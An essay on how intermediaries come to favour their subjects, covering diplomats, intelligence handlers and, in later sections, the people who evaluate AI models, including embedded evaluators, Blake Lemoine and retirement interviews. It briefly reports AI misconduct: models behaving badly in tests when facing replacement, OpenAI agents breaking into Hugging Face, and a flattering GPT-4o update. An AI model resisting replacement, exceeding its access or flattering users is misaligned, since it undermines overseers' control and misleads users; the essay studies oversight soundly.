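In 1971 Pakistan was two halves separated by India. The Awami League, a party from the eastern half, had won the country's first free parliamentary elections the previous December, and in late March the military ruler, General Yahya Khan, sent the army against the party's supporters. The United States had a consulate in the eastern capital, Dacca, under Archer Blood, and an embassy in Islamabad under Joseph Farland. Blood's staff lived among the people the army was attacking, while Farland dealt with the government that had ordered the attack.

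On 27 March Blood reported that soldiers had surrounded a district of old Dacca where about 10,000 Hindus lived, burned houses and butchered people. The Daily Star's *Cables of genocide* quotes the passage, in which Blood names the Indian Deputy High Commissioner as his source. Naming him let readers see why they might want confirmation, since India was Pakistan's enemy. In a later cable from the consulate, titled "Selective Genocide", Blood wrote of "a reign of terror" and of growing evidence that the army was systematically targeting Hindus and Awami League supporters, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

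Washington did not respond as the consulate had hoped, and on 6 April the staff sent a formal dissent. They called the killing of Hindus genocide and accused their own government of failing to denounce atrocities or the suppression of democracy. ADST's *Our Government Has Evidenced Moral Bankruptcy* (2014), an oral history, counts 29 colleagues who joined Blood, though other counts differ. Blood gave the message a low classification so that it would circulate widely in Washington, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *How the US envoy exposed genocide in East Pakistan* (2023).

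Farland wanted something milder. In his *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Pakistan* (1971), sent to Kissinger on 21 April, he called the events "extremely disconcerting and frustrating" but argued for a posture that would keep some American influence with Pakistan's government. A hostile reader could have accused Blood of being captured by the victims and Farland of being captured by the generals.

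#### What Washington could have checked

The two posts disagreed much less about what had happened than about what to do. Notes to *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*, the State Department's official edition of the dissent, record that Farland defended his staff's right to send it. His embassy had also proposed registering serious concern, and he suggested reviewing the policy of staying out of Pakistan's internal affairs. Farland had strong professional reasons to stay on good terms with Yahya Khan's government. When an ambassador in that position also thinks a protest is warranted, a decider should give his opinion more weight than the same opinion from someone with no ties to either side.

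Washington also had somewhat independent readers of the consulate's reports. On the day of the dissent, nine officials there, mostly South Asia specialists from the State Department, wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers to say they shared the consulate's views. They were not living under curfew in Dacca, but they had made careers in the region and must have relied heavily on the consulate's cables. Still, they had a decent record, since the department's South Asia specialists had foreseen such a crisis and urged the administration to prevent it (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011).

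There were two other ways to check the consulate's reports. Some Bengalis were attacking non-Bengali Muslims in the same weeks, and a consulate that had sided with the Bengalis would probably have played this down, so someone could have checked how its cables covered those attacks. The claim that the army was singling out Hindus also implied that large numbers of Hindus would flee to India, where American diplomats could have looked for them within weeks. About 10 million refugees left East Pakistan over the nine months of the war.

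These checks apply to factual claims, on which Blood was a reliable source. They could not settle whether Washington should denounce Pakistan. On that question, it made sense to hear from both posts and to treat the dissenters' anger as a sign of how strongly they felt rather than as further evidence.

Better checking probably would not have changed the outcome. Kissinger's own staff had written to him on 28 March about the killings. The National Security Archive gives two reasons for the American tilt towards Pakistan: Nixon's opening to China, for which Yahya Khan was a go-between, and Nixon's friendship with Yahya Khan. The China opening may well have been enough on its own. Still, the American with the most questionable personal tie to Yahya Khan was Nixon, who made the decision, and rotating Foreign Service officers would not have affected that tie. As at Waco, the advice of the people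 on the spot reached the deciders, who set it aside.

### The case for a sympathetic ambassador

David Lindsey argues that governments should want diplomats who lean somewhat towards the host country. He starts from the fact that any government can threaten to retaliate unless another government changes a policy, so the threat alone doesn't show that it would follow through.

In his model, a foreign government adopts a policy that may harm the leader of another country. The leader can force the foreign government to drop it, for instance with sanctions, but this costs him *c*, so he does it only when the policy harms him by more than *c*. The diplomat knows how large the harm is, but the foreign government does not. She tells it either that she objects or that she does not. She feels the same harm as the leader, less a known amount *β* that stands for her sympathy with the host. She therefore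 objects only when the harm to the leader is greater than *β*, and does not raise small grievances that an unsympathetic diplomat would.

The diplomat's silence on small matters makes her objections more believable. After an objection, the chance that the leader is willing to act equals the chance that the harm exceeds *c*, divided by the chance that it exceeds *β*. Lindsey gives an example in which a conflict costs each side 1, the leader is willing to act in half of all cases, and the policy is worth about 2 to the foreign government. An unbiased diplomat objects so often that the odds that the leader will act after an objection are about 1.5 to 1. The foreign government gives way when the odds exceed the policy's value to it, so it almost never does, and conflict is common. With *β* at about 0.5, the odds rise to about 2.6 to 1. The foreign government then drops its policy in 69 per cent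 of all cases, and conflict occurs in about 0.5 per cent.

Too much sympathy is bad for the leader. If *β* reaches 1, the diplomat objects only when the leader would really fight. Every objection then succeeds, but the foreign government drops its policy in only 50 per cent of cases, because the leader no longer wins anything by bluffing. Lindsey proves that the best amount of sympathy is above zero and below *c*, whatever the probabilities. The proof assumes that the foreign government knows roughly how sympathetic the diplomat is and believes that she speaks freely. It also assumes that she and her leader agree on which harms are worse, even if they disagree about how bad those harms are.

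#### Walter Hines Page

Lindsey's main historical case is Walter Hines Page, a publisher and known admirer of Britain whom President Wilson sent to London in 1913. Lindsey examines eight disputes from Page's time in London. In five, Page supported Wilson's demands and the British made concessions, while in the other three he let the British know that he disagreed with Wilson, and they stood firm.

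The cotton dispute of 1915 is one of the more persuasive examples. Britain, at war with Germany, decided on 14 July to treat cotton as contraband, which threatened growers in the American South. Robert Lansing, the Secretary of State, protested to the British ambassador in Washington the next day and got no apparent concession. On 19 July Page gave the same warning to Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, and within hours the Cabinet was reconsidering. Britain later imposed the ban but bought enough American cotton to keep the price up, at an estimated cost of £20 million. But Grey had opposed the ban all along, and the Cabinet kept no formal minutes in 1915, so Page's influence on the decision is partly a guess.

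Employing Page also caused problems for Washington. In 1914 Lansing and Wilson asked him to present Grey with a compromise on naval blockade as if it were Page's own idea. Page presented it but refused to call it his own, and explained why he opposed it. The next year, in a letter complaining about an American protest, he referred to the British as "us". Wilson called him home in the summer of 1916 "to get some American atmosphere into him again", but Lansing found his views unchanged. By then officials in Washington largely ignored what he wrote.

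This discounting was mostly sensible, but it also led them into a mistake. In July 1916 Britain published a blacklist of American firms, and Edward House, Wilson's closest adviser, blamed Page for not arguing Wilson's case. Page had received no advance notice of the list and protested emphatically once he learned of it.

#### Messages out and reports home

Lindsey models what a diplomat tells the host. By contrast, he finds that a leader who needs information or advice does best with someone biased towards the leader's own side, and he suggests giving the two jobs to different people. Wilson came close to this when he used Page to speak to the British and listened to House. Sympathy for the host could therefore make an ambassador better at delivering a warning but worse at judging whether it had worked.

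Most embassies do both jobs. Spokojny, a former diplomat, thinks Lindsey goes too far in treating reporting as something intelligence agencies can handle, since thousands of diplomats still write reports and American ambassadors regularly join National Security Council meetings by video. According to Spokojny, Lindsey's later book adds a model in which hosts tell a sympathetic envoy more. That would give an ambassador better information for his reports, but he wouldn't necessarily draw better conclusions from it.

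For his book *Delegated Diplomacy*, Lindsey collected more than 1,300 biographies of diplomats from declassified intelligence records. He finds that leaders are much more likely to send diplomats to countries the diplomats already sympathise with. So an ambassador accused of clientitis may have been fond of his hosts before he arrived. But the records sort sympathies crudely, into pro-Western and pro-Communist, and Spokojny notes that the analysis cannot test whether sympathetic envoys get better results. In *Diplomacy as a Lab Experiment*, a review for The Foreign Service Journal, Jett (2023) finds none of the case studies particularly convincing and objects that Lindsey doesn't distinguish career diplomats from political appointees or one kind of government from another.

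### What changes when an ambassador leaves

Matt Malis tests the effect of ambassadors on events in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (2021). Malis assumes that diplomats want good relations with their host country more than anyone else in their government does, and that they have real influence over policy towards it. A new ambassador needs time to acquire that influence. If this is right, relations should suffer temporarily whenever an ambassador leaves.

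Using data on American representation around the world from 1960 to 2014, Malis finds that a change of ambassador reduces US exports to the country and raises the risk of a militarised dispute with it. Governments sometimes withdraw an ambassador when relations are already going wrong, so he uses the State Department's three-year rotation to separate the effect of the departure from its causes. When an ambassador leaves because three years are up, and not because of a quarrel, what follows is more likely to be an effect of the departure.

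That is the strongest evidence in the debate that ambassadors make a difference, but it isn't evidence of capture. A departing ambassador takes away contacts and knowledge as well as sympathies, and the loss of any of them could produce the same result. Washington itself also usually wants to sell more American goods and avoid a military confrontation. Malis and Thrall (2025) extend the research to embassies' influence on cooperation with their hosts, but they assume that diplomats prefer cooperation more strongly, so their work can't confirm it.

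The department keeps ambassadors' tours short partly so that they won't grow too close to their hosts, but Malis's result suggests that each change of ambassador brings a period of weaker trade and greater danger. A deputy who stays on through the change could prevent some of the damage if the main cause is the loss of the ambassador's contacts, but if the cause is the loss of the ambassador's sympathy for the hosts, the deputy would have to share that sympathy to help.

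## How a captured intermediary carries the subject's case to the deciders

David Ormsby-Gore could have kept London in the dark during the missile crisis without writing a false sentence. A captured intermediary has at least six ways of helping a subject that need no lie:

- choosing what to report, as when a negotiator tells the commander that the man in the shop let an employee phone home, but not that he has reloaded the gun;
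- framing it, as when an embassy officer calls the arrest of the opposition's leaders a security operation;
- timing it, as when a case officer mentions a source's missed meetings a week after headquarters has renewed her pay;
- vouching for the subject, as when a handler writes that in eight years the source has never let him down;
- resolving complaints about the subject, as when headquarters asked Smith to find out whether Leung was betraying him;
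- telling the subject what the deciders want to hear, as when an ambassador advises his hosts to free one famous prisoner before Washington reviews its aid.

Honest intermediaries do most of these things too. Every report leaves something out, and a negotiator is supposed to tell the man in the shop what would reassure the commander. The difference is whether the advice changes the danger or only how it looks. Sending out an employee leaves fewer people at risk, but if the man only stops shouting on the phone, the commander hears that he is calmer while he still has two people at gunpoint.

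Such coaching also defeats the independent-reader test, because the second reader sees the same improved behaviour. Resolving complaints may do the most harm, because an outsider's warning then goes to the person with the most reason to explain it away. Vouching is easier to deal with, since a controller can cross it out and see what evidence is left.

Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish bias by commission, where a signal may be false, from bias by omission, where a signal that would have revealed the truth may never arrive. A captured intermediary's bias is mostly by omission. Even a warning that is merely late leaves the decider with no warning when the decision is made. So the decider mainly needs to know how much to infer from hearing nothing.

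### What silence and alarms are worth

Suppose an intelligence service has 1,000 secret sources, of whom 200 are unsafe, meaning they really work for the other side. Before headquarters hears from a source's handler, it should put the chance that the source is unsafe at 20 per cent.

As an illustration, a sound handler might flag 80 per cent of unsafe sources and mistakenly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. A captured handler, who takes more convincing, might flag only 30 per cent of unsafe sources and 2 per cent of safe ones. Nobody appears to have measured the real rates in any of the three professions.

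| | All handlers sound | All handlers captured |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about unsafe sources | 160 | 60 |
| Alarms about safe sources | 80 | 16 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 67% | 79% |
| Silence about unsafe sources | 40 | 140 |
| Silence about safe sources | 720 | 784 |
| Chance of danger after silence | 5% | 15% |

With sound handlers, 40 of the 760 sources whose handlers said nothing are unsafe, or about 5 per cent. With captured handlers, the figure is 140 of 924, or about 15 per cent. A captured handler's silence is weak evidence of safety because he would probably have kept quiet whether the source was safe or not.

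However, a captured handler's alarms are more reliable than a sound handler's. He has to overcome his own leaning before he writes anything against the source, so he no longer raises an alarm on weak evidence. Capture removes four-fifths of the false alarms but only about three-fifths of the true ones, which raises the chance that any given alarm is right from 67 to 79 per cent. This does little to make up for the missed warnings, since headquarters no longer hears about 100 unsafe sources that sound handlers would have reported.

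The higher figure also holds only if capture makes the handler harder to convince. If he instead lost alarms at random and passed on three out of every eight, headquarters would get 60 true alarms and 30 false ones, and an alarm would still mean a 67 per cent chance of danger. If he hid the most damaging evidence, as Smith hid Leung's refusal to take a polygraph test, his remaining alarms could even be less reliable than a colleague's.

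### Why a decider might want a biased adviser

The political scientist Randall Calvert gave the best-known argument that biased advice can be useful. His 1985 paper, *The value of biased information*, models a rational decision-maker with imperfect advisers. Calvert finds that, under some reasonable conditions, this person should choose to hear from one side, even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no other advantage. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy. If an adviser known to favour a proposal unexpectedly opposes it, the leader has stronger evidence that something is wrong with it than if a neutral adviser had opposed it.

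Headquarters can get more use out of captured handlers than sound ones if it prizes its sources and drops one only when it thinks the chance of danger is above 70 per cent. A sound handler's alarm brings its estimate to only 67 per cent, so it keeps the source whatever he reports. A captured handler's alarm brings the estimate to 79 per cent, so headquarters acts. It drops 76 sources, 60 of them unsafe.

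It would lose that advantage if the handlers could say more than yes or no, because sound handlers could then grade their alarms and headquarters could act on the strongest. Calvert's argument is therefore a better reason to take a captured handler's alarm seriously than to seek out captured handlers.

Newspaper readers seem to discount endorsements that they could have predicted from the paper's bias. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. A left-leaning newspaper moved its readers less by endorsing the Democrat than a neutral or right-leaning one did, and the reverse held for Republicans. Endorsements from extremely biased newspapers had little or no influence. The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements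 affect election, study shows* (2008) reports that a predictable endorsement shifted less than 1 per cent of voters' preferences and a surprising one up to 3 per cent.

A laboratory experiment was less encouraging. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) asked 201 people to guess whether a ball was blue or red after consulting one of two kinds of expert. An expert who favoured blue told the truth if he knew the colour and said "blue" if he didn't, so when he said "red" the ball had to be red. The participants knew these rules, yet after hearing "red" from such an expert they still guessed blue at least one time in seven. Deciders who react like this would waste some of the most informative reports a captured intermediary sends.

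### What discounting can recover

Those newspaper readers had often had years to learn which way their paper leaned. Headquarters may have no idea that a handler has changed.

A more cautious headquarters might keep a source only if the chance of danger is below 10 per cent. That limit makes sense if one unsafe source cancels the benefit of nine safe ones, so the last column below adds one point for each safe source kept and subtracts nine for each unsafe one.

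| | Safe sources kept | Unsafe sources kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound handlers, believed | 720 | 40 | 360 |
| Captured handlers, believed to be sound | 784 | 140 | −476 |
| Captured handlers, correctly discounted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound handlers, wrongly discounted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If headquarters doesn't know about the capture, it takes silence to mean a 5 per cent chance of danger when the true chance is 15 per cent. It keeps 924 sources, 140 of them unsafe, and does worse than if it had ignored its handlers and kept none.

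To discount correctly, headquarters redoes the calculation with the captured handlers' rates. It finds that silence leaves a 15 per cent chance of danger, which is above its limit, so it keeps no one. Discounting avoids the loss of 476 points but can't produce the gain of 360 points that sound handlers would have brought. Headquarters now has the right average for the 924 quiet files but can't tell which 140 belong to unsafe sources, because the handlers left out the facts that would separate them.

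A headquarters with a looser limit, such as 17 per cent, could still use a captured handler's silence. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), which builds on Calvert's model, reaches a similar result for a policy maker deciding whether to start a project. She ignores an adviser who is strongly biased against her own inclination and learns most from one who shares it. By the same reasoning, a handler's sympathy for his source does the least harm when headquarters knows about it and is already inclined to trust the source.

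Headquarters will seldom be sure whether a handler is captured. If it thinks the chance is even, his silence leaves about an 11 per cent chance of danger, just over the cautious limit. With these rates, headquarters should still rely on his silence when the chance of capture is below 43 per cent. It shouldn't discount his silence because of a rumour. If he is in fact sound, doing so loses all the value he provided, as the table's last row shows.

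Even so, people seem more likely to trust silence too much than too little. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses about it. A service that waits ten years to learn that a source betrayed it gets almost no such feedback.

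Accurate information about the adviser can help. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes experiments in which people expected too much of their advisers until the researchers gave them accurate expectations about each one. To apply this, headquarters would need to know each handler's alarm rates, which it can estimate only by testing him on cases where it already knows the answer.

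### Why reports grow coarser

So far the handler has only raised an alarm or kept quiet. Asking him for an exact figure may not get more out of him if he wants something different from headquarters, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can say anything, true or false, without penalty, and ends up revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further apart their interests are, the less the receiver can learn.

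Suppose a source's danger is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 1, and headquarters wants to restrict the source to exactly that degree. The handler wants the restrictions 0.1 lower. If headquarters believed his figures, he would report a danger of 0.6 as 0.5. Headquarters would learn to add 0.1 to every figure, and he would then report the same danger as 0.4, so headquarters could not believe any exact figure for long.

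Headquarters can still believe the handler if he uses only two broad grades. Suppose he reports only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. Headquarters responds to each grade with the average of its range, 0.35 for the low grade and 0.85 for the high one. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the handler wants restrictions of 0.6, halfway between the two responses, so he doesn't mind which grade he gives. At any higher level he prefers to give the high grade, because the low one would leave the source freer than even he thinks wise. He therefore has no reason to lie, but headquarters can no longer tell a danger of 0.1 from one of 0.65.

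Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*, MIT course notes) derives an equation for where the lines between grades must fall in this version of the model. If *b* is the gap between what the two sides want, each grade must cover a range 4*b* wider than the next more alarming grade does. In the example, the ranges are 0.7 and 0.3 wide, a difference of 0.4. Since the ranges must add up to 1, the two sides can sustain *N* grades only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. That allows seven grades when *b* is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the handler's reports carry no information.

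The gap also moves the line between the grades. With only two grades, a handler who wanted exactly what headquarters wanted would put the line at 0.5. A bias of 0.1 moves it to 0.7, so the reassuring grade covers more cases and the alarming one covers only serious ones. The captured handlers in the table show the same pattern.

Crawford and Sobel's model assumes a sender who knowingly distorts his reports, but a captured intermediary usually doesn't realize he is doing so. Suppose a handler sincerely underestimates every danger by 0.1. Headquarters can add 0.1 to his figures and lose almost nothing. But if he notices the correction and thinks it is unfair to his source, he may start writing lower figures to offset it, and he then behaves much as the model predicts. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, find something similar in a model where a more sophisticated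 listener may interpret advice better and yet receive worse advice. Headquarters might do better to discount a handler's reports without telling him how heavily, though he will probably guess once it stops taking his advice.

The adviser in Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2008) is closer to a sincerely captured handler. He shares the decision-maker's aims but starts from a different belief about the facts. A bigger difference gives him more reason to gather information but also leads him to reveal less of it. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should pick an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. If handlers behave this way, a captured one may leave much of what he knows about his source out of his reports, and a controller would learn more from his raw notes than from his summaries.

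### When two intermediaries stay silent

Headquarters could put two handlers on each source. If neither raises an alarm, that is less reassuring the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

Two sound handlers who judge independently both miss an unsafe source only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Out of the 1,000 sources, both stay silent about 8 unsafe ones and 648 safe ones, so a source that neither warns about has about a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. Two captured handlers who err independently both stay silent about 98 unsafe sources and 768 safe ones, so the chance is about 11 per cent. If the captured handlers always err together, the second adds no information and the chance is still 15 per cent.

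Most captured pairs would probably fall between 11 and 15 per cent. Two officers who share an office, read each other's notes and owe their reputations to the same source will be near the top of that range, and the unit that existed only to run Stakeknife must have been very near it. Even at the bottom of the range, it would take five captured handlers, all silent and all judging independently, to reassure headquarters as much as one sound handler does.

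Replacing one of the two captured handlers with a sound one helps far more. If the two then judge independently and both stay silent, the chance of danger is about 4 per cent. Robertson (2011), in *Biased advice*, similarly found that when laypeople took expert advice, the presence of an unbiased adviser affected their performance more than anything else did. Telling people about an adviser's bias helped when they could also consult an unbiased one, but they were poor judges of whether they needed to.

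If a sound handler raises an alarm and a captured one says nothing, the chance of danger is about 59 per cent, not much below the 67 per cent for the sound handler's alarm alone, so headquarters would be wrong to treat the alarm and the silence as cancelling out. Wolitzky's notes describe a way to keep both handlers honest even if headquarters doesn't know which one is sound. If their accounts differ, the decider does something they both dislike, so neither gains by lying. But real handlers can disagree honestly, and two captured handlers could agree on a story beforehand.

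A second adviser can also make the first less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser close to her own views, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. An adviser consulted alone may tell the truth because a lie would move the leader further than even he wants. When she consults two, each report moves her less, so a lie may move her about as far as he wants. She is then sometimes better off dropping the adviser closer to her views, so that the better-informed one stays honest. This applies to advisers who choose what to report in order to influence the leader. A handler who sincerely believes in his source will probably report much the same with or without a colleague, so headquarters still gains by giving him a sound one.

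## Whether an AI system's handlers would become its advocates

Several groups of people do a handler's work with AI models, though AI companies don't call anyone a handler. Testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. Engineers use it all day to write software and see what it gets wrong. A few staff interview models about their preferences. Outside organisations also test models, and OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. All of these people report on the model, and executives decide what happens to it.

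Much of this contact is unlikely to make handlers fond of a model. Albert Ziegler's team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for the big developers. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a CNBC report, he describes the daily work as undramatic. His team might find, for instance, that a model produces nonsense when a request arrives in an odd format. This is very different from a negotiator listening to an armed man talk about his divorce. Staff who ask a model how it feels about retirement are much closer to the negotiator's position.

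Nobody appears to have published a study of whether handlers grow partial to the AI models they work with. Such a study could compare what handlers report about a model with what strangers conclude from the same logs. The available evidence consists of a few public episodes, experiments on ordinary users, and companies' responses to bad test results.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since acted rather differently.

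Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, had started work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six-member team has a desk, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Customer data, privileged legal exchanges and the design of the models are off limits. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say so publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

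OpenAI's arrangement came a month later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a safety researcher interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the two can't have a substantive conversation until OpenAI has been brought in. OpenAI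 replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged.

The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that outsiders miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. But evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to identify with it.

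These evaluators are intermediaries in the strict sense, because they can investigate and report but can't stop a model's training or release. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar quoted by 凤凰网, contrasts them with the examiners inside large American banks, who can order a bank to drop a line of business. She adds that after a crisis, people often accuse even those examiners of being too close to the bank.

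An embedded evaluator might side with the company's staff rather than with the model. These loyalties can be hard to tell apart, because an evaluator who has come to like the safety team and one who has come to like the model may both write a mild report before a release. If the company wanted to retrain or retire the model, the first would probably go along with it, and the second might object.

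Most of the safeguards concern money. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. METR says it takes no funding from the big laboratories, though it accepts free access to their models. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic has also engaged, has closer business ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It also mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against assessing a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

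Rules about money don't stop an evaluator from identifying with the people they work beside. In the surveys of auditors and bank supervisors, a strong professional identity offered some protection, but one of Anthropic's conditions may weaken it for METR's six-person embedded team. Even METR researchers who deal with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. The restriction protects confidential information, but it also cuts the team off from the colleagues best placed to tell them they have become too lenient.

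Apollo works under a different restriction at OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction keeps friendly colleagues' reassurances out of the report, but it can also keep out an employee's warning, which seems the greater loss. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees.

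### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known handler to take a model's side is Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing a conversational model called LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language, and he came to believe that it was a person. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient. Two senior people looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. In June Google put him on paid leave, and he told his story to the Washington Post and published a transcript of a conversation with LaMDA. Google fired him in July.

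Lemoine's advocacy was so open that his superiors easily discounted it. A tester who shared his feelings but only left two bad answers out of a report would have been harder to notice and could have done more harm.

Lemoine also published enough for strangers to apply the independent-reader test. In the transcript, which he edited together from several conversations, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA agrees. A reader who had never used the system would notice that Lemoine's question had already supplied the idea. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it gave her the answer it thought she wanted. He may well have been right about how the model worked, but the same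 explanation would account for the answers it gave him.

According to the Post, Lemoine reached his conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and then tried to run experiments to prove it. Experiments deserve extra checking when the person designing them has already made up his mind.

Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who made such claims. That is some evidence that handlers seldom go as far as Lemoine did. It is weaker evidence that milder sympathy is rare, since an engineer who half agreed with him had little reason to tell the company. LaMDA was also a crude system by the standards of 2026, and people have much longer and more varied dealings with its successors.

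### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest campaign on behalf of a model came from customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people found GPT-4o warmer, and users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Users campaigned again, but OpenAI went ahead.

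These people weren't intermediaries, because nobody at OpenAI relied on them for an account of the model. The campaign still shows that attachment to a model can turn into organised pressure on those who decide what happens to it, though it doesn't show how common this is. A tenth of one per cent of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people, but the great majority had moved on, and some who stayed may have preferred the way GPT-4o wrote.

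An earlier episode with the same model is better evidence about handlers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The testers, whose job was to examine the model, had noticed a problem that did not show up in the approval figures. A decider who dismissed them as too close to the model and trusted the users instead would have made the same mistake.

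### Interviewing a model before its retirement

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Its staff's work now includes interviewing each model before retirement about its development and use, and recording any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences. It gave several reasons for the policy, including that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, that users come to value particular models, and that models might have interests that matter morally.

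In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed broadly neutral feelings about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic drew up a standard procedure and published some guidance for those users. In early 2026 the company kept another model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users after its retirement. It also set up a newsletter for the model's essays, because Opus 3 had expressed interest in continuing to share its thoughts.

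A staff member who interviews a model and passes its preferences to management does much the same work as a negotiator relaying demands. Spamann's law students leaned towards their assigned side after less than an hour, so interviewers would probably lean towards the model's. However, they only have to record the model's preferences, not argue for them, and a standard list of questions leaves less room for their own hopes to affect the result. Everyone who reads the result also knows that it presents the model's side.

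The requests that Anthropic has granted so far were harmless and easy to fulfill. The company would learn much more about its interviewers, and about itself, from a request that required it to give something up, such as a model asking not to be retrained.

### What a month of conversation does

Controlled studies of attachment to AI have used members of the public. In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, but they chose how much to use it, so those who were already struggling may have used it more. Personal conversation left people slightly lonelier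 than open-ended conversation did but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot, so talking about one's feelings evidently doesn't always increase attachment.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to isolating the effect of a model's manner. They altered the internal activity of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

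On scales of 0 to 100, people who talked to the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than those who talked to the cold ones. They also felt 10 points better understood and moved 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

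Participants enjoyed the conversations less over time, even as they grew more attached to the AI. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. An intermediary in that state might truthfully say that the novelty had worn off and still be reluctant to lose the AI.

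Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. The researchers rated 100 ordinary models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had grown steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

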